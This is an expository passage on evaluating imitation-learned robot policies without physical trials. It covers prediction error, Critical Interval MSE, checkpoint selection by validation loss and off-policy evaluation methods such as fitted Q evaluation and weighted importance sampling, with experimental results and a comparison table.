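Researchers often judge a cloned policy by how well it predicts the actions in held-out data. This is misleading if the held-out data are of mixed quality. On the auxiliary roundabout data, the policy with the lowest prediction error takes C half the time, because the drivers in the data do. The held-out data should therefore come from the expert.

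Even then, the error covers only states that the expert visits, and it can be low when the policy fails in the most familiar of them. Suppose a driver waits at the give-way line for ten seconds and then pulls out. At ten records per second, 99 records show the car holding still and one shows it starting to move. A policy that always holds still predicts 99% of the actions correctly but never enters the roundabout.

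Cowling found the same failure on the real arm. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and compared their prediction errors with the results of 930 attempts. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts the arm never left its resting position, because the demonstrations began with a pause and the policy had learned to stay still.

Removing the pause from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although the prediction error looked slightly worse. Cowling also proposes checking the policy without any attempts on the robot, by showing it the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and seeing whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Cowling has not yet tested this check.

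Prediction error was somewhat informative. With 200 demonstrations, the policies SmolVLA and π0.5 had almost equal errors and succeeded about equally often once the arm had started to move (71% and 73%). But SmolVLA often failed to start, so its overall success rate was 38%, compared with 73% for π0.5. Within each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, but only because both improved with more demonstrations. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would do better.

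Averaging errors over all moments is another weakness. When a robot moves a bottle, the path through the air hardly matters, but the few moments when its gripper closes do. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts errors only in critical intervals, which an AI agent finds by watching the videos. It also smooths the predicted actions as the robot would during a real attempt and allows small differences in timing.

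The comparison covered 27 policies in simulation across 49 tasks. A perfect measure would have a rank correlation of −1 with success, meaning that policies with lower error always succeeded more often. The ordinary error had a correlation of −0.61 and the new measure −0.87. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which scored lowest on the new measure. Restricting the error to critical intervals, with no other change, accounted for most of the improvement in correlation.

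The new measure was less reliable when different people had recorded the training and validation data. When a real robot had to pull out a plug in new surroundings, the measure's correlation with success was +0.40, so policies with lower errors tended to do worse. A policy can have a high error just because it moves in a different style from the person in the validation data.

### Choosing a checkpoint without trials

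Training saves many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and someone has to choose one. The robomimic study found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can perform far worse than the best one. On a task called Square, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of attempts, but the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On another task, Transport, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. More validation data did not help, and the success rate often rose while the validation loss was also rising.

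Cowling's results suggest one reason for the mismatch, at least for policies that generate actions from noise. The loss for these policies measures how well the network removes various amounts of noise from actions, not the quality of the final action. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose two- to fivefold, while the error of the generated actions stayed level or fell. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training after 10% of the planned steps, with action errors up to 41% higher than at the end of training.

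Action error is therefore the better guide to when to stop training. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, ranking five checkpoints from 20,000 to 100,000 steps by action error put them in the right order. Cowling also recommends using it for this purpose, though he tested only final checkpoints on the robot.

Another approach, from offline reinforcement learning, is to estimate a policy's return from recorded rewards. Fitted Q evaluation does this by training a value function for the policy and averaging its values. *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) used it to choose among hundreds of checkpoints on nine Walker2d data sets. The rank correlation between estimated and true returns averaged about zero. On a scale where the worst candidate scores 0 and the best 1, the chosen policy averaged 0.09, while a random choice would have averaged 0.43. The method did worse than chance, perhaps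 because it favours policies with overestimated values.

In 2022, Qin, Zhang and colleagues extended the benchmark to 52 tasks, including power management and sales promotion. They added weighted importance sampling, which uses the recorded returns but gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy is likely to produce. Each weight is a product of probability ratios, one per step. If the new policy makes each action in a 200-step trajectory 5% more likely than the old one did, the weight is about 17,000. A few trajectories can therefore dominate the estimate, and a small effective sample size would be a sign of this.

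The table gives average ranks among ten policies and methods, where lower is better. CRR is critic-regularized regression.

| How they chose the policy | Cloning | CQL | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| By running it in the simulator | 5.04 | 2.19 | 4.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 3.33 | 4.35 | 4.56 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 3.77 | 4.60 | 4.42 |

CQL was clearly best when the researchers could test every candidate policy, but cloning did better than both CQL and the other method when they had to choose a policy using only recorded data. A method with many settings has more chances to produce an excellent policy, but a poor estimate of performance is also more likely to lead to choosing a bad one. An imitation learner would also have to rely on learned rewards.

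If nobody can try the policy out, the safest approach is to choose the method and its settings in advance, preferably using a similar task that has a simulator. Action error on held-out expert demonstrations, measured in the critical moments, can then be used to decide when to stop training and whether a run has failed, but not to pick the best of several similar runs. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, and although the action errors differed by only about 1%, the arm started to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 attempts. Someone choosing among such runs from the records alone should expect an average result.
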